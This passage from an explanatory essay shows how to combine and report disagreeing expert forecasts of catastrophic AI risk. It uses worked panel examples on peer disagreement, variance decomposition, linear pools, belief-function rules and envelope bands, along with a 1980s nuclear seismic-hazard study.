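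Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to differences in worldview. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and compared the arrival of advanced AI to the arrival of humans, after which many large mammals died out.

The groups' estimates were much closer when the team asked about more kinds of harm over a longer period. The severe outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

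| Probability of at least one severe outcome from AI | Skeptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Within about a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The medians for the separate periods don't add up to the last row, because the middle answer for each period can come from a different person.)

Much of the dispute concerns when harm would happen and how bad it would be. Counting a longer list of harms, with the deadline still at 2100, reduces the ratio between the two groups' medians from 167 to less than 5. Also extending the period reduces it to 1.3. Both groups gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the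 concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

The groups disagree about extinction even though their totals of 30% and 40% are similar. The concerned group's median probability of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. Adding outcomes on which the groups roughly agree makes their totals more similar without reducing that disagreement. Even on the thousand-year question, at least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave a higher risk than the median skeptic.

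These forecasts date from spring 2023, and both groups might answer differently today. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by many of the same researchers, appears to be the journal version of the same study rather than a repeat of it. Most of the cruxes will have answers by the end of 2030, and those answers will at least show which group was better at short-term forecasts.

### Whether Panel B should become Panel A

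Panel B's experts might learn of each other's estimates and regard each other as peers, meaning that they have equally good evidence and judge it equally well. Each could then stay certain of her own estimate or spread her belief as Panel A's experts do.

The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen defend conciliationism, the view that people should move towards peers who disagree with them. In an example of Christensen's, two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If both are usually right about such sums, each should become much less sure of her answer. Applied to the Panel B expert who is certain of 0.004%, the argument has four steps:

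1. Before the comparison, she had no reason to think herself more likely to be right than any of the other four.
2. The five estimates are incompatible, so at least four of the experts are wrong.
3. She can't dismiss the others on the ground that her own reasoning supports 0.004%, because the disagreement casts doubt on that very reasoning.
4. She therefore has no independent reason to favour her own estimate, and should consider all five equally likely to be right.

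If one of the five rates is the true one, an expert on Panel B should give each a probability of one-fifth. The others on her panel should do the same, and their estimates would then match Panel A's. The pooled distribution would stay the same, but the experts would be uncertain instead of disagreeing. If all five rates might be wrong, she should also give some probability to other rates, which would make her range wider than Panel A's.

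Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, supports this result if the experts are slightly less than certain. Suppose one expert gives 96% to her own rate and 1% to each of the other four. She also thinks that each of her peers had a 96% chance of naming the true rate and a 1% chance of naming any particular wrong one, independently of the others. The answers she hears are then 96 times as likely if a given peer is right as if she is. This cancels her 96-to-1 preference for her own rate, so she ends up giving 20% to each of the five rates.

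The calculation depends on how reliable she considers the others. If she thought they named the true rate only 80% of the time, she would assign a 60% probability to her own rate and 10% to each of theirs. If she is completely certain, as Panel B's experts are, she can't change her view, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. She could join Panel A only by deciding that she was wrong to be certain.

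Thomas Kelly, a philosopher who defends a more steadfast view, objects that the conciliationist argument leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 0.02%, and one expert read it correctly while the other four made mistakes. Conciliationism would require her to give up a well-supported belief and adopt the same compromise estimate as the four who reasoned badly. Kelly accepts that the opinions of peers are evidence, but he thinks the original evidence still counts, so the expert who read it correctly may stay more confident than the others.

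Conciliationists can reply that she can't use this advice, since the four mistaken experts feel just as sure that they read the evidence correctly. Equal weights seem a sensible starting point for someone outside the panel who can't judge the reasoning. Kelly's objection gives that person a reason to examine the experts' arguments before settling for equal weights.

For AI risk, the step most open to doubt is the assumption that the experts are peers. Elga himself argues that in tangled disputes, the two sides often disagree about so many related matters that neither regards the other as a peer. This fits the skeptics and the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues report that they largely didn't trust each other's analyses. A conciliationist could accept both sides remaining confident if each had a reason to distrust the other besides the other's forecast. A better forecasting record would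 be such a reason, but nobody has one for events as distant as 2100.

A theorem by Robert Aumann leads to a similar conclusion. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, rational people can't disagree about a probability if they started from the same prior beliefs and their present probabilities and rationality are common knowledge among them. So if people still disagree after a long debate, at least one of these conditions must be false. They may be rational but have started from different priors, as the two groups' views about how fast the world changes suggest.

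The groups still disagreed after eight weeks of debate, which is decent evidence that a lack of contact between them wasn't the main reason for their disagreement. This isn't evidence about which group is right, and it doesn't show that the participants were sure of their forecasts. Many of them stressed how unreliable such long-term forecasts are, and a person can stick with a forecast because she has heard nothing that would justify changing it.

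Agreement after a debate can be just as hard to interpret. If Panel B's experts all followed the conciliationist argument before the research team recorded their answers, their answers would produce the same table as Panel A's. The team couldn't know that each of the five experts had once been certain of a different rate unless it had also asked them before they talked.

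## Separating uncertainty from disagreement, and whether they add up

A research team that has each expert's full distribution can calculate how much of a panel's spread comes from uncertainty and how much from disagreement. The calculation uses the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose the team picks one of the five experts at random and then picks a rate at random according to her beliefs. That rate may be far from the panel's mean because she is unsure, because her own mean is far from the panel's, or for both reasons. By the law of total variance, the two contributions add up exactly:

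pooled variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For n experts with means m₁ to mₙ, variances v₁ to vₙ and an overall mean m, the right-hand side is (1/n) Σ vᵢ + (1/n) Σ (mᵢ − m)². The first term measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the second measures their disagreement.

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, neighboring candidate rates in the running example are 0.699 apart. The squared distances of the five rates from the middle value are 1.954, 0.489, 0, 0.489 and 1.954, which average 0.977. Each expert in Panel A has a variance of 0.977, and all five have the same mean. Each expert in Panel B has zero variance, and the variance of their means is 0.977.

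A third panel, Panel C, is more like a real one. Each expert favours a different rate. She puts half of her belief on that rate and spreads the other half evenly over all five, so her favourite gets 60% and each of the others gets 10%. The panel's average distribution is again one-fifth on every rate, so its total variance is also 0.977. On the logarithmic scale, each expert's mean lies halfway between her favourite and the middle rate, which is 0.5% for the expert who favours 2.5%. The variance of the means is therefore a quarter of what it would be if each expert were certain of her favourite.

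| | Average of experts' own variances | Variance of their means | Total | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.977 | 0 | 0.977 | 0% |
| Panel B | 0 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 100% |
| Panel C | 0.733 | 0.244 | 0.977 | 25% |

In Panel C, an expert who puts 60% on one rate has that rate as her median, so the medians run from 0.004% to 2.5%, as in Panel B. A chart of medians alone would make the two panels look equally divided, although three-quarters of the variance in Panel C comes from the experts' own uncertainty.

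### What the split depends on

Panel C would split 75 to 25 on any scale, because every expert mixes her favourite with the same even spread. For most panels, the split depends on the scale. Suppose one expert is torn evenly between 0.004% and 0.02%, and another between 0.5% and 2.5%. Disagreement accounts for 90% of their pooled variance on the logarithmic scale, but only 53% in percentage points, where the 2-point gap between the second expert's two rates is large. A report that gives a split therefore has to name the scale.

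The split also depends on the tails of each distribution, which experts rarely spell out. Survey teams usually ask for two or three quantiles and fill in the rest with a standard curve. A Panel A expert's quartiles are 0.02% and 0.5%. An expert who puts 40% probability on a rate of 0.02%, 20% on 0.1% and 40% on 0.5% has the same quartiles and median but rules out the two extreme rates. Her variance is 0.39 instead of 0.98. A team that knew only the quartiles would have to guess which variance to use.

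If the experts give only single numbers, the team can't calculate how unsure each expert is of their own estimate, and has to ask them for ranges. The team can still apply the law to a yes-or-no event, because an expert who gives the event a probability p has a full distribution over its two outcomes, with a variance of p(1 − p). That variance measures how unsure the expert is about whether the event will happen. Suppose one person puts existential catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 25%, which were the starting medians of the skeptics and the concerned group. Disagreement then makes up 14% of the pooled variance, and the other 86% is uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen, not about the estimates themselves.

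Another limitation of variance is that its disagreement term compares only the experts' means. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that a similar split holds for a large family of other measures, with disagreement defined as the distance between whole distributions. One of the simpler measures is the chance that two independent draws from a distribution give different values. That chance is 80% for each panel's average distribution. For a single expert, it is 80% in Panel A, zero in Panel B and 60% in Panel C. Disagreement therefore accounts for 20 of Panel C's 80 percentage points, again a quarter.

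The variance and two-draw measures don't always match. The Panel A expert and the expert who rules out the extreme rates have the same mean on the logarithmic scale, so disagreement contributes nothing to the variance. By the two-draw measure, it contributes about 5% of the total.

### The split among experts on AI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applies the law of total variance to real forecasts. For most numerical questions, each expert gave a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers, using a beta distribution for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit and a gamma distribution for those with only one. They averaged the curves and split the variance of the resulting distribution. Across all questions on which experts could express their uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from within experts and 51% from between them.

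Those figures come from the first three survey waves, in 2025, and from questions on topics such as benchmark scores, drug sales and driverless taxis. They may not apply to the probability of a catastrophe, where experts have much less data to agree on. They also depend on the fitted curves below the 25th and above the 75th percentile, where the researchers warn that their results may be less reliable.

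One of the questions was what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert's forecast was 18%, and the paper gives three ranges around it:

| Range | How the researchers obtained it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3% to 34.6% | Middle half of the average distribution | Uncertainty and disagreement together |
| 9% to 30% | Middle half of the experts' medians | Disagreement |
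| 9% to 28% | Median of the 25th percentiles and median of the 75th percentiles | Typical own uncertainty |

The three ranges measure different things, and the lower two are similar only because the experts happen to be about as unsure as they are divided. Their widths, 21 points for disagreement and 19 for uncertainty, don't add up to the pooled width of 27.3 because variances add and widths don't. Widths combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 28. This rule is exact only for bell-shaped curves, but it shows why removing one source of spread narrows the pooled range by less than that source's own width. If all the experts adopted the same median and kept their own ranges, the pooled range would still be about 19 points wide.

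The 9% to 28% range runs from the median of the experts' 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles, so it need not match any one expert's range. On the same question, the standard deviation of the average distribution rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance due to the experts' own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%. Both their uncertainty and their disagreement were greater for the later date, but disagreement grew proportionally more. For the share of drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, the experts' own uncertainty instead rose from 41% of the variance for 2027 to 48% for 2040.

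*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later survey by many of the same researchers, divides the variance further, by scenario. The researchers asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public to forecast the US economy, both overall and if AI progressed rapidly. In their hypothetical example, forecaster A expects growth of 8% a year after rapid progress and 2% otherwise, while forecaster B expects 6% and 2.4%. A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and B gives it 10%, so their overall forecasts are 4.4% and 2.76%. If B also gave rapid progress a 40% chance, the gap would shrink from 1.64 points to 0.56, so most of their disagreement is about how fast AI will develop.

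Among the real experts, by contrast, disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from beliefs about the pace of progress. The proportion of variance due to disagreement also varied a great deal with the question and the group. In forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force, disagreement accounted for 16% of the variance among AI experts for 2030 and 62% for 2050. Among superforecasters, the 2050 figure was 26%. An average such as "roughly half" is therefore a poor guide to any single question, and a report has to calculate the proportion for each.

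### When adding the two parts gives the wrong width

The law of total variance is arithmetic and holds for every panel, but the pooled variance isn't necessarily the right width for a forecast. Publishing the linear pool as a forecast implies that outcomes will miss its mean by about as much as its variance suggests. The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia both publish averages of this kind from their surveys of economic forecasters. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, prove that if the individual forecasters judge their own errors correctly, the pool is too wide.

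In their basic example, an outcome Y is the sum of X₁, X₂ and U. In the simplest case, the three are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster observes only X₁, the other only X₂, and nobody observes U.

1. The forecaster who knows X₁ predicts that Y will equal X₁. She misses X₂ and U, so her error has a variance of 2, and she reports that variance. Her colleague does the same with X₂.
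2. The average of their predictions is (X₁ + X₂)/2. It misses Y by (X₁ + X₂)/2 + U, which has a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.
3. Each prediction differs from the average by half of X₁ − X₂. The square of that distance, which is their disagreement, is 0.5 on average.
4. The linear pool adds the disagreement to the reported variance and arrives at 2.5.

The right answer is 2 minus the disagreement, and the linear pool gives 2 plus the disagreement. The minus sign comes from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

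average squared error of the forecasters = squared error of the average forecast + disagreement

If two people predict 1 and 3 and the outcome is 4, their squared errors are 9 and 1, with an average of 5. The average forecast is 2, and its squared error is 4, which is the average individual error of 5 minus the disagreement of 1. So for a given level of individual error, the more the forecasters disagree, the better their average does. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the forecasters disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, and averaging combines some of that knowledge, but not all of it. Someone who had observed both signals would add them and have an error variance of only 1.

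Knüppel and Krüger propose a "centered" linear pool, which shifts every expert's distribution to the panel's mean before averaging. Its variance here is 2, which is still too large, but by half as much as the ordinary pool's. It did better than the ordinary pool in their simulations and on inflation forecasts.

The proof assumes that each forecaster's stated variance equals her average squared error, which is one way of being calibrated. Knüppel and Krüger think this assumption fits best when the forecasts come from statistical models, and they acknowledge that the extra width can help when the individual variances are too small. AI risk estimates come mostly from people, and experts in other fields have tended to give ranges that are too narrow.

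Panel B violates the assumption as badly as any panel could, because its experts all state variances of zero and at most one of them can be right. The average forecast on the logarithmic scale is 0.1%. If the true rate is equally likely to be any of the five forecasts, the expected squared error of that average is 0.977, which equals the variance of the linear pool. The disagreement here makes up for uncertainty that the experts should have stated. The centered pool would move all five forecasts to 0.1% and leave no uncertainty.

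For Panel C, the answer depends on how good its experts are. If they were calibrated over many such questions, the average forecast would have an error variance of 0.733 − 0.244 = 0.489 and would typically miss by a factor of 5. If the true rate is equally likely to be any of the five, the error variance is 0.977 and the typical miss is a factor of nearly 10. We can't tell from the panel's answers which of these is right. In general, the linear pool has the correct width on average if the experts' squared errors exceed their stated variances by twice the disagreement. In Panel C, the squared errors would have to be about two-thirds larger than the stated variances.

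That much overconfidence is quite plausible for AI risk, so adding the two parts seems a reasonable default. But the disagreement term then serves as a rough allowance for overconfidence, and its size isn't tied to how overconfident the experts are. Five calibrated experts with different information would get the same allowance as five overconfident ones.

### Disagreement as a substitute for uncertainty

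Many economic surveys collect only point forecasts, so researchers have often used the spread of those forecasts to measure uncertainty. They assume that people disagree more when the future is harder to predict.

The example with two signals shows how this can fail. If the variance of U rises from 1 to 10, each forecaster's error variance rises from 2 to 11, but their disagreement stays at 0.5 on average because neither of them observes U. Anything that would surprise all the experts equally has this effect. With equal weights, the disagreement in this example also doesn't help predict when the average forecast will miss badly, because the disagreement depends only on the difference between X₁ and X₂, while the error depends on their sum and on U.

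Economists have compared uncertainty and disagreement directly, using surveys that ask forecasters for probability distributions as well as point forecasts. Zarnowitz and Lambros did so for the United States in 1987 and found that the spread of the point forecasts tended to understate the forecasters' uncertainty. Rich and Tracy studied the European Central Bank's survey and found hardly any relationship between how unsure the forecasters were and how much they disagreed.

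Disagreement can even fall while uncertainty rises. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models forecasters who see the state of the world only occasionally. As their information gets older, they become less sure of the present state and rely more on the long-run average, which is the same for all of them, so their forecasts converge. Members of an AI risk panel might similarly agree because they have little recent evidence and all fall back on the same historical base rate.

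Disagreement can appear to work as a proxy for uncertainty when it only reflects how hard the question is. In *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a council of AI advisors forecast price changes. Its average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the advisors agreed most and 21.1 points in the quarter where they agreed least. But the errors of a baseline forecast that prices wouldn't change rose almost identically, from 9.9 to 21.2 points. The advisors disagreed more about prices that then moved a lot, so their agreement was a sign of an easy question and gave no reason to trust the council more than the baseline.

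### Combining single probabilities

A report that gives a single number has to combine the experts' probabilities, and the usual methods treat the three panels very differently. Suppose the research team asks each expert for the probability of a severe incident next year. Everyone in Panel A answers 0.625%. In Panel B, the answers are the five candidate rates. In Panel C, each expert averages over her own beliefs and gives 0.31%, 0.32%, 0.36%, 0.56% or 1.56%.

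| Combined probability for next year | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.625% | 0.625% | 0.625% |
| Panel B | 0.625% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Panel C | 0.625% | 0.36% | 0.50% |

(The geometric mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product, which is the same as averaging their logarithms.)

The method affects the result only when the experts disagree, but it can then change the result by a factor of six. A reader who sees 0.625% in one report and 0.1% in another might conclude that one panel was more worried, even though both figures could come from the same five experts.

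The arithmetic mean depends heavily on the highest answers, while the geometric mean depends heavily on the lowest. If the Panel B expert at 0.004% lowered her estimate by a factor of a thousand, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall from 0.1% to 0.025%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. This is a practical problem when skeptics give answers such as one in a billion.

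The better method depends on why the experts disagree. If the five rates in Panel B are rival theories, one of which is true, someone who finds them equally credible should use the arithmetic mean, because it is the probability of an incident given those beliefs. If instead each expert estimated the same rate with a random error, and the errors are as likely to multiply the rate by five as to divide it by five, they tend to cancel on a logarithmic scale. The median or geometric mean would then be closer to the truth. The first case seems closer to AI risk, because random error probably doesn't explain the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group.

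There is also a mathematical argument for the linear pool, but it doesn't settle the matter because it depends on the choice of distance measure. Krüger proves that, for his whole family of measures, the linear pool has the smallest average distance to the experts' distributions, which makes it the most central summary of their views. With a different measure, the one associated with the logarithmic scoring rule, a geometric type of pool is the most central.

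Another popular method averages the experts' forecasts quantile by quantile, so the combined median, for example, is the average of their medians. Krüger finds that such combinations can be better calibrated than the linear pool. But each Panel B expert is certain of a single rate, so all her quantiles equal that rate. The panel's combined quantiles would therefore all equal the average of the five rates, and the combined forecast would show no uncertainty even though the experts disagree.

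### Turning conflict into ignorance

Lohn's confidence triplets [C, N, I] separate ignorance from belief, but a rule for combining them may not separate ignorance from disagreement. Two such rules come from the theory of belief functions and are named after the statistician Arthur Dempster and the computer scientist Ronald Yager.

Both rules begin by multiplying each share of one expert's triplet by each share of the other's. A product counts towards C if both shares stand for catastrophe, or if one does and the other stands for ignorance. The same goes for N, with no catastrophe in place of catastrophe. If both shares stand for ignorance, the product counts towards I. The remaining products, which multiply one expert's share for catastrophe by the other's share for no catastrophe, make up the conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest until it adds up to one.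 Yager's rule adds the conflict to I.

Suppose one expert is fairly sure a catastrophe will happen and assigns [0.9, 0, 0.1], while another is fairly sure it won't and assigns [0, 0.9, 0.1]. The products are 0.09 for C, 0.09 for N and 0.01 for I, and the conflict is 0.81. The table compares them with two experts who both say they know very little.

| | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
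| Opposed: [0.9, 0, 0.1] and [0, 0.9, 0.1] | [0.47, 0.47, 0.05] | [0.09, 0.09, 0.82] |
| Both ignorant: [0.05, 0.05, 0.9] twice | [0.09, 0.09, 0.81] | [0.09, 0.09, 0.82] |

Dempster's rule represents the opposed pair as a panel that has nearly all the relevant knowledge and finds the evidence evenly balanced. That is hard to accept, since the two experts contradict each other. Yager's rule gives a more cautious result, but it is the same to two decimals for the opposed and ignorant pairs, so a reader of the combined triplet could not tell a sharp dispute from shared ignorance. A report that uses Yager's rule should therefore print the conflict as a separate figure (0.81 for the opposed pair and 0.005 for the ignorant pair).

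The rules do no better with the five rates of the running example. Panel B's experts are each certain of a different rate, so all of the product is conflict. Dempster's rule would have to divide by zero, and Yager's gives complete ignorance. Panel A's experts have identical beliefs, but each spreads hers over five rates, so when two experts are combined, four-fifths of the product pairs different rates. Yager's rule counts those pairs as conflict, and with all five experts it turns more than 99.8% of the panel's belief into ignorance.

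Both rules also assume the experts have independent evidence. Either rule combines two opinions of [0.5, 0, 0.5] into [0.75, 0, 0.25], which is too confident if both experts based their opinions on the same papers.

### Mixing respondents in a risk model

Some models of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps, which may come from a survey. Froolow's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) does this with an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an existential catastrophe requires a series of steps to go wrong. A computer repeatedly draws a probability for each step from the range of survey answers and multiplies these probabilities together. The result is a distribution of overall risks, most of them low and a few very high. Froolow concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is lower than the usual averages suggest.

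A small invented survey shows how the method works. There are three steps, and for each of them half the respondents say 90% and the other half say 10%. If the computer draws the three answers independently, the overall risk comes out as follows:

| Answers drawn | Overall risk | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 72.9% | 1 in 8 |
| Two of 90%, one of 10% | 8.1% | 3 in 8 |
| One of 90%, two of 10% | 0.9% | 3 in 8 |
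| 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 8 |

Half of the draws give a risk below 1%, but the mean is still 12.5%, the same figure one gets by multiplying the average answers for each step. The probability of a catastrophe therefore stays the same for anyone who accepts the simulation's assumptions. Most of that probability comes from a minority of cases, which is useful to know if we could learn from further research which case we are in.

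The essay borrows its approach from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilisations. That paper's inputs include quantities such as the share of suitable planets on which life arises. This share has a true value, and the range given for it reflects how uncertain scientists are about that value. The spread of survey answers about AI instead shows how much the respondents disagree.

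Someone who considers all the respondents equally likely to be right has good reason to read the spread as uncertainty about the world, which amounts to treating Panel B as Panel A. But she should then draw whole respondents, keeping each person's answers together. Suppose that the people who said 90% in the invented survey said it for all three steps, and that the others said 10% for all three. The first group's overall risk is 72.9% and the second's is 0.1%, so the mean is 36.5%. Drawing the steps independently produces mostly risks of 8.1% and 0.9%, which no respondent believes, and it cuts the mean by about two-thirds. Part of a low result could therefore come from combining the answers of people who disagree. A modeller can check this by multiplying each respondent's own answers first and then looking at the spread.

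## Envelope bands, from the lowest value to the highest

A research team can build an envelope band in two ways. It can take each expert's point estimate and report the lowest and the highest. Or it can take each expert's whole interval and report the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. In the running example, the choice matters most for Panel A:

| | Envelope of medians | Envelope of 90% intervals |
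|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.1% to 0.1% | 0.004% to 2.5% |
| Panel B | 0.004% to 2.5% | 0.004% to 2.5% |
| Panel C | 0.004% to 2.5% | 0.004% to 2.5% |

The envelope of medians leaves out the experts' own uncertainty. Panel A's band has no width, so the panel looks certain even though everyone on it is unsure. The envelope of intervals includes that uncertainty but mixes it with disagreement, and all three panels get the same band.

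Both versions also depend on details that a report can easily omit. If the team used 60% intervals instead of 90% ones, Panel A's band would shrink to 0.02%–0.5% and Panel B's would stay the same, so Panel A would again look more certain than Panel B. A band of point estimates depends on how the question is worded. Panel C's best guesses of the rate differ by a factor of 625, but its probabilities of an incident next year differ only by a factor of five, from 0.31% to 1.56%.

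### The case for enveloping

The main argument for envelopes comes from probability bounds analysis, a branch of risk analysis that uses upper and lower bounds on probabilities when exact ones are hard to justify. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003), a report for the US Sandia National Laboratories, recommends enveloping when an analyst is confident that at least one source is right but doesn't know which, because if any source is right, the envelope has to contain the truth.

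For example, an engineer might find water in a sealed compartment that must have come from either condensation or a leak. If she can't tell which, she can use a range that covers both. An analyst who trusted every source could get a narrower range by using only the overlap of the sources' intervals. That method fails for Panel B because its estimates don't overlap.

Ferson and colleagues also define an envelope for whole probability distributions, and this one does differ between the panels. For each rate, the team asks each expert for the probability that the true rate is that high or lower, then records the lowest and highest answers. The two curves form a probability box, or p-box.

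| Probability that the true rate is at most | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Panel B | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 100% |
| Panel C | 10 to 60% | 20 to 70% | 30 to 80% | 40 to 90% | 100% |

Panel A's box is a single curve because its experts agree, and the curve's gradual rise shows how unsure they are. In Panel B the bounds are as far apart as they can be, and in Panel C they are 50 points apart at every rate below the highest. A team that has the full distributions therefore loses a lot of information if it publishes only the two ends of the range.

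Even when its premise holds, enveloping produces a band at least as wide as the widest input, so one expert who answers "anywhere from 0 to 100%" makes the whole band 0 to 100%. Ferson and colleagues point out that leaving out such uninformative answers doesn't solve the problem, because a less extreme interval can still be wide enough to obscure the rest.

An envelope also covers any gaps between the experts' estimates. Panel B's band includes a rate of 1%, which all five of its members consider impossible.

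### Whether any expert is right

Enveloping assumes that at least one expert on the panel is right, which may be false. Ferson and colleagues compare it to police officers who responded to a disturbance at Albuquerque's airport, arrested 14 people and released all but one the same day. Officers who can't tell which witnesses to believe may arrest everyone who is accused, but if all the witnesses are lying or mistaken, the culprit may be someone nobody named.

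In the ice-sheet study, the true value for one question was at or above the 95th percentile of 18 of the 20 experts. The envelope of all twenty 90% intervals would still have contained it, because the other two experts had set their upper ends higher. But a panel of five drawn at random from the twenty would have had a 55% chance of including neither of those two.

Envelopes of point estimates work well if the experts' errors are independent. If each of five experts is equally likely to be too high or too low, the band misses the true value only one time in 16, when all five err in the same direction. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers and may share the same blind spots, so their band probably misses more often. The engineer could list every way for water to enter the compartment, but nobody has such a list of the ways a general-purpose AI system could cause a catastrophe,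 so the whole panel may overlook a danger that no member's interval then accounts for.

A one-off event such as human extinction may have no true probability. If it has none, an envelope of the experts' credences shows the range of opinion on the panel but does not bound the risk.

### Larger panels and wider bands

Adding an expert can widen an envelope but never narrow it. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the lowest and highest is about 2.3 standard deviations with five experts and 5.0 with a hundred. The last row of the table below assumes that opinions are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about three).

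| Number of experts | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected range in standard deviations | 2.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Typical ratio of highest to lowest estimate | 15 | 74 | 320 | 1,700 |

An envelope tends to widen as the panel grows, even though the experts in every column come from the same population and are no more divided in the last column than in the first. In a survey of a thousand researchers, one answer of 0% and one of 100% are enough to produce the widest band possible. Readers who compare the envelopes of two reports therefore need to know how many people each team asked. A sampling interval has the opposite problem, since it shrinks as the panel grows. The width of the middle half of the answers depends much less on panel size and settles at about 1.35 standard deviations.

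The ends of an envelope can also shift a lot when the other forecasts hardly change. During the debate that Rosenberg and colleagues ran, the ratio between the skeptics' highest and lowest forecasts fell from 30 million to 20,000, while their median stayed close to 0.1%. A reader who saw only the envelope would think the skeptics had converged dramatically, although most of them had barely changed their minds.

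### One expert in the seismic hazard studies

In the 1980s, nuclear engineers faced the problem of an expert whose estimates were extreme. The US Geological Survey had warned that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston in 1886 could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the federal regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), working with the utilities, then estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Both relied heavily on expert judgement because strong earthquakes are rare in the region.

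According to a later National Research Council review, the two studies ranked the sites in much the same order but gave very different absolute figures, with Livermore's consistently higher. The studies differed by orders of magnitude on the mean yearly probability that shaking at a site would exceed a given level.

Livermore's bands were very wide even though they ran only from the 15th to the 85th percentile, not from the lowest value to the highest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a summary of results for ten test sites, in which the upper end was typically about 40 times the lower end for weak shaking and more than 100 times for strong shaking. The bands combined each expert's own uncertainty with the disagreement among experts, and on average the two were similar in size. In one example, the band was about twice as wide as one based only on the experts' best estimates.

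Expert 5, one of the experts on ground motion (how strongly the earth shakes at a given distance from an earthquake), had an outsized effect on these results. According to the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), a standard for the department's own facilities, Livermore itself recognised in 1987 that his input could dominate the upper percentiles, especially at sites built on rock. The guidelines also report that critics questioned how he had adapted ground-motion data from the western United States to the East, and doubted that his model fitted eastern recordings as well as the other experts' models did.

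The Department of Energy let sites covered by both studies either keep an older set of hazard values or use the median curves from the two studies, with expert 5's model left out of Livermore's. Medians were the most stable results in both studies. The use of expert 5's model was still disputed while the standard was being drafted. One reviewer, whose comments the department printed, objected that a new draft had put the model back in, which raised an average of peak ground acceleration by about 25% to 40%.

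Expert 5 explained only part of the gap between the two studies. Researchers at Livermore eventually traced the gap to how the experts' inputs had been collected, and the National Research Council reports that correcting for this reduced the differences in the mean from orders of magnitude to small factors. Expert 5 also changed his model, according to *Seismic Hazard Position Use Of LLNL AE5*, which is part of the same standard. The narrower study was not necessarily better. EPRI had settled on three ground-motion models after a workshop, and the Department of Energy thought this might have understated the uncertainty.

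The guidelines for expert elicitation that followed, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), include a way to reduce an outlier's influence. They define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who can't support it with solid data or reasoning. If a panel of five represents a community of a hundred specialists, and the outlier admits that no one else in that community would agree, a weight of one-hundredth is fairer than one-fifth.

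Reducing an outlier's weight changes a panel's mean but not its envelope. Suppose the expert at 2.5% in Panel B is an outlier in this sense. Cutting her weight from a fifth to a hundredth, and dividing the rest equally among the other four, lowers the panel's mean from 0.625% to 0.18%. The envelope stays at 0.004% to 2.5% as long as she is on the panel. Low outliers also matter more for envelopes than for means. Budnitz and colleagues see little need to reduce the weight of an expert with an unusually low estimate, since it hardly affects the mean, but that estimate alone sets the bottom of an envelope.

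The case against expert 5 rested partly on measured shaking. A team that wanted to drop the most alarmed or most relaxed member of an AI risk panel would have no comparable measurements, and would be choosing after seeing whose answers stood out. It could instead publish results with and without that member, as *Seismic Hazard Position Use Of LLNL AE5* does for expert 5 at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina.

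### An envelope of AI risk forecasts

Rosenberg and colleagues published the lowest and highest forecasts in each of their two groups. Across both groups, the 22 participants' first answers for the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 0.0000001% to 65%. Each participant gave a single probability, so this band is an envelope of point estimates.

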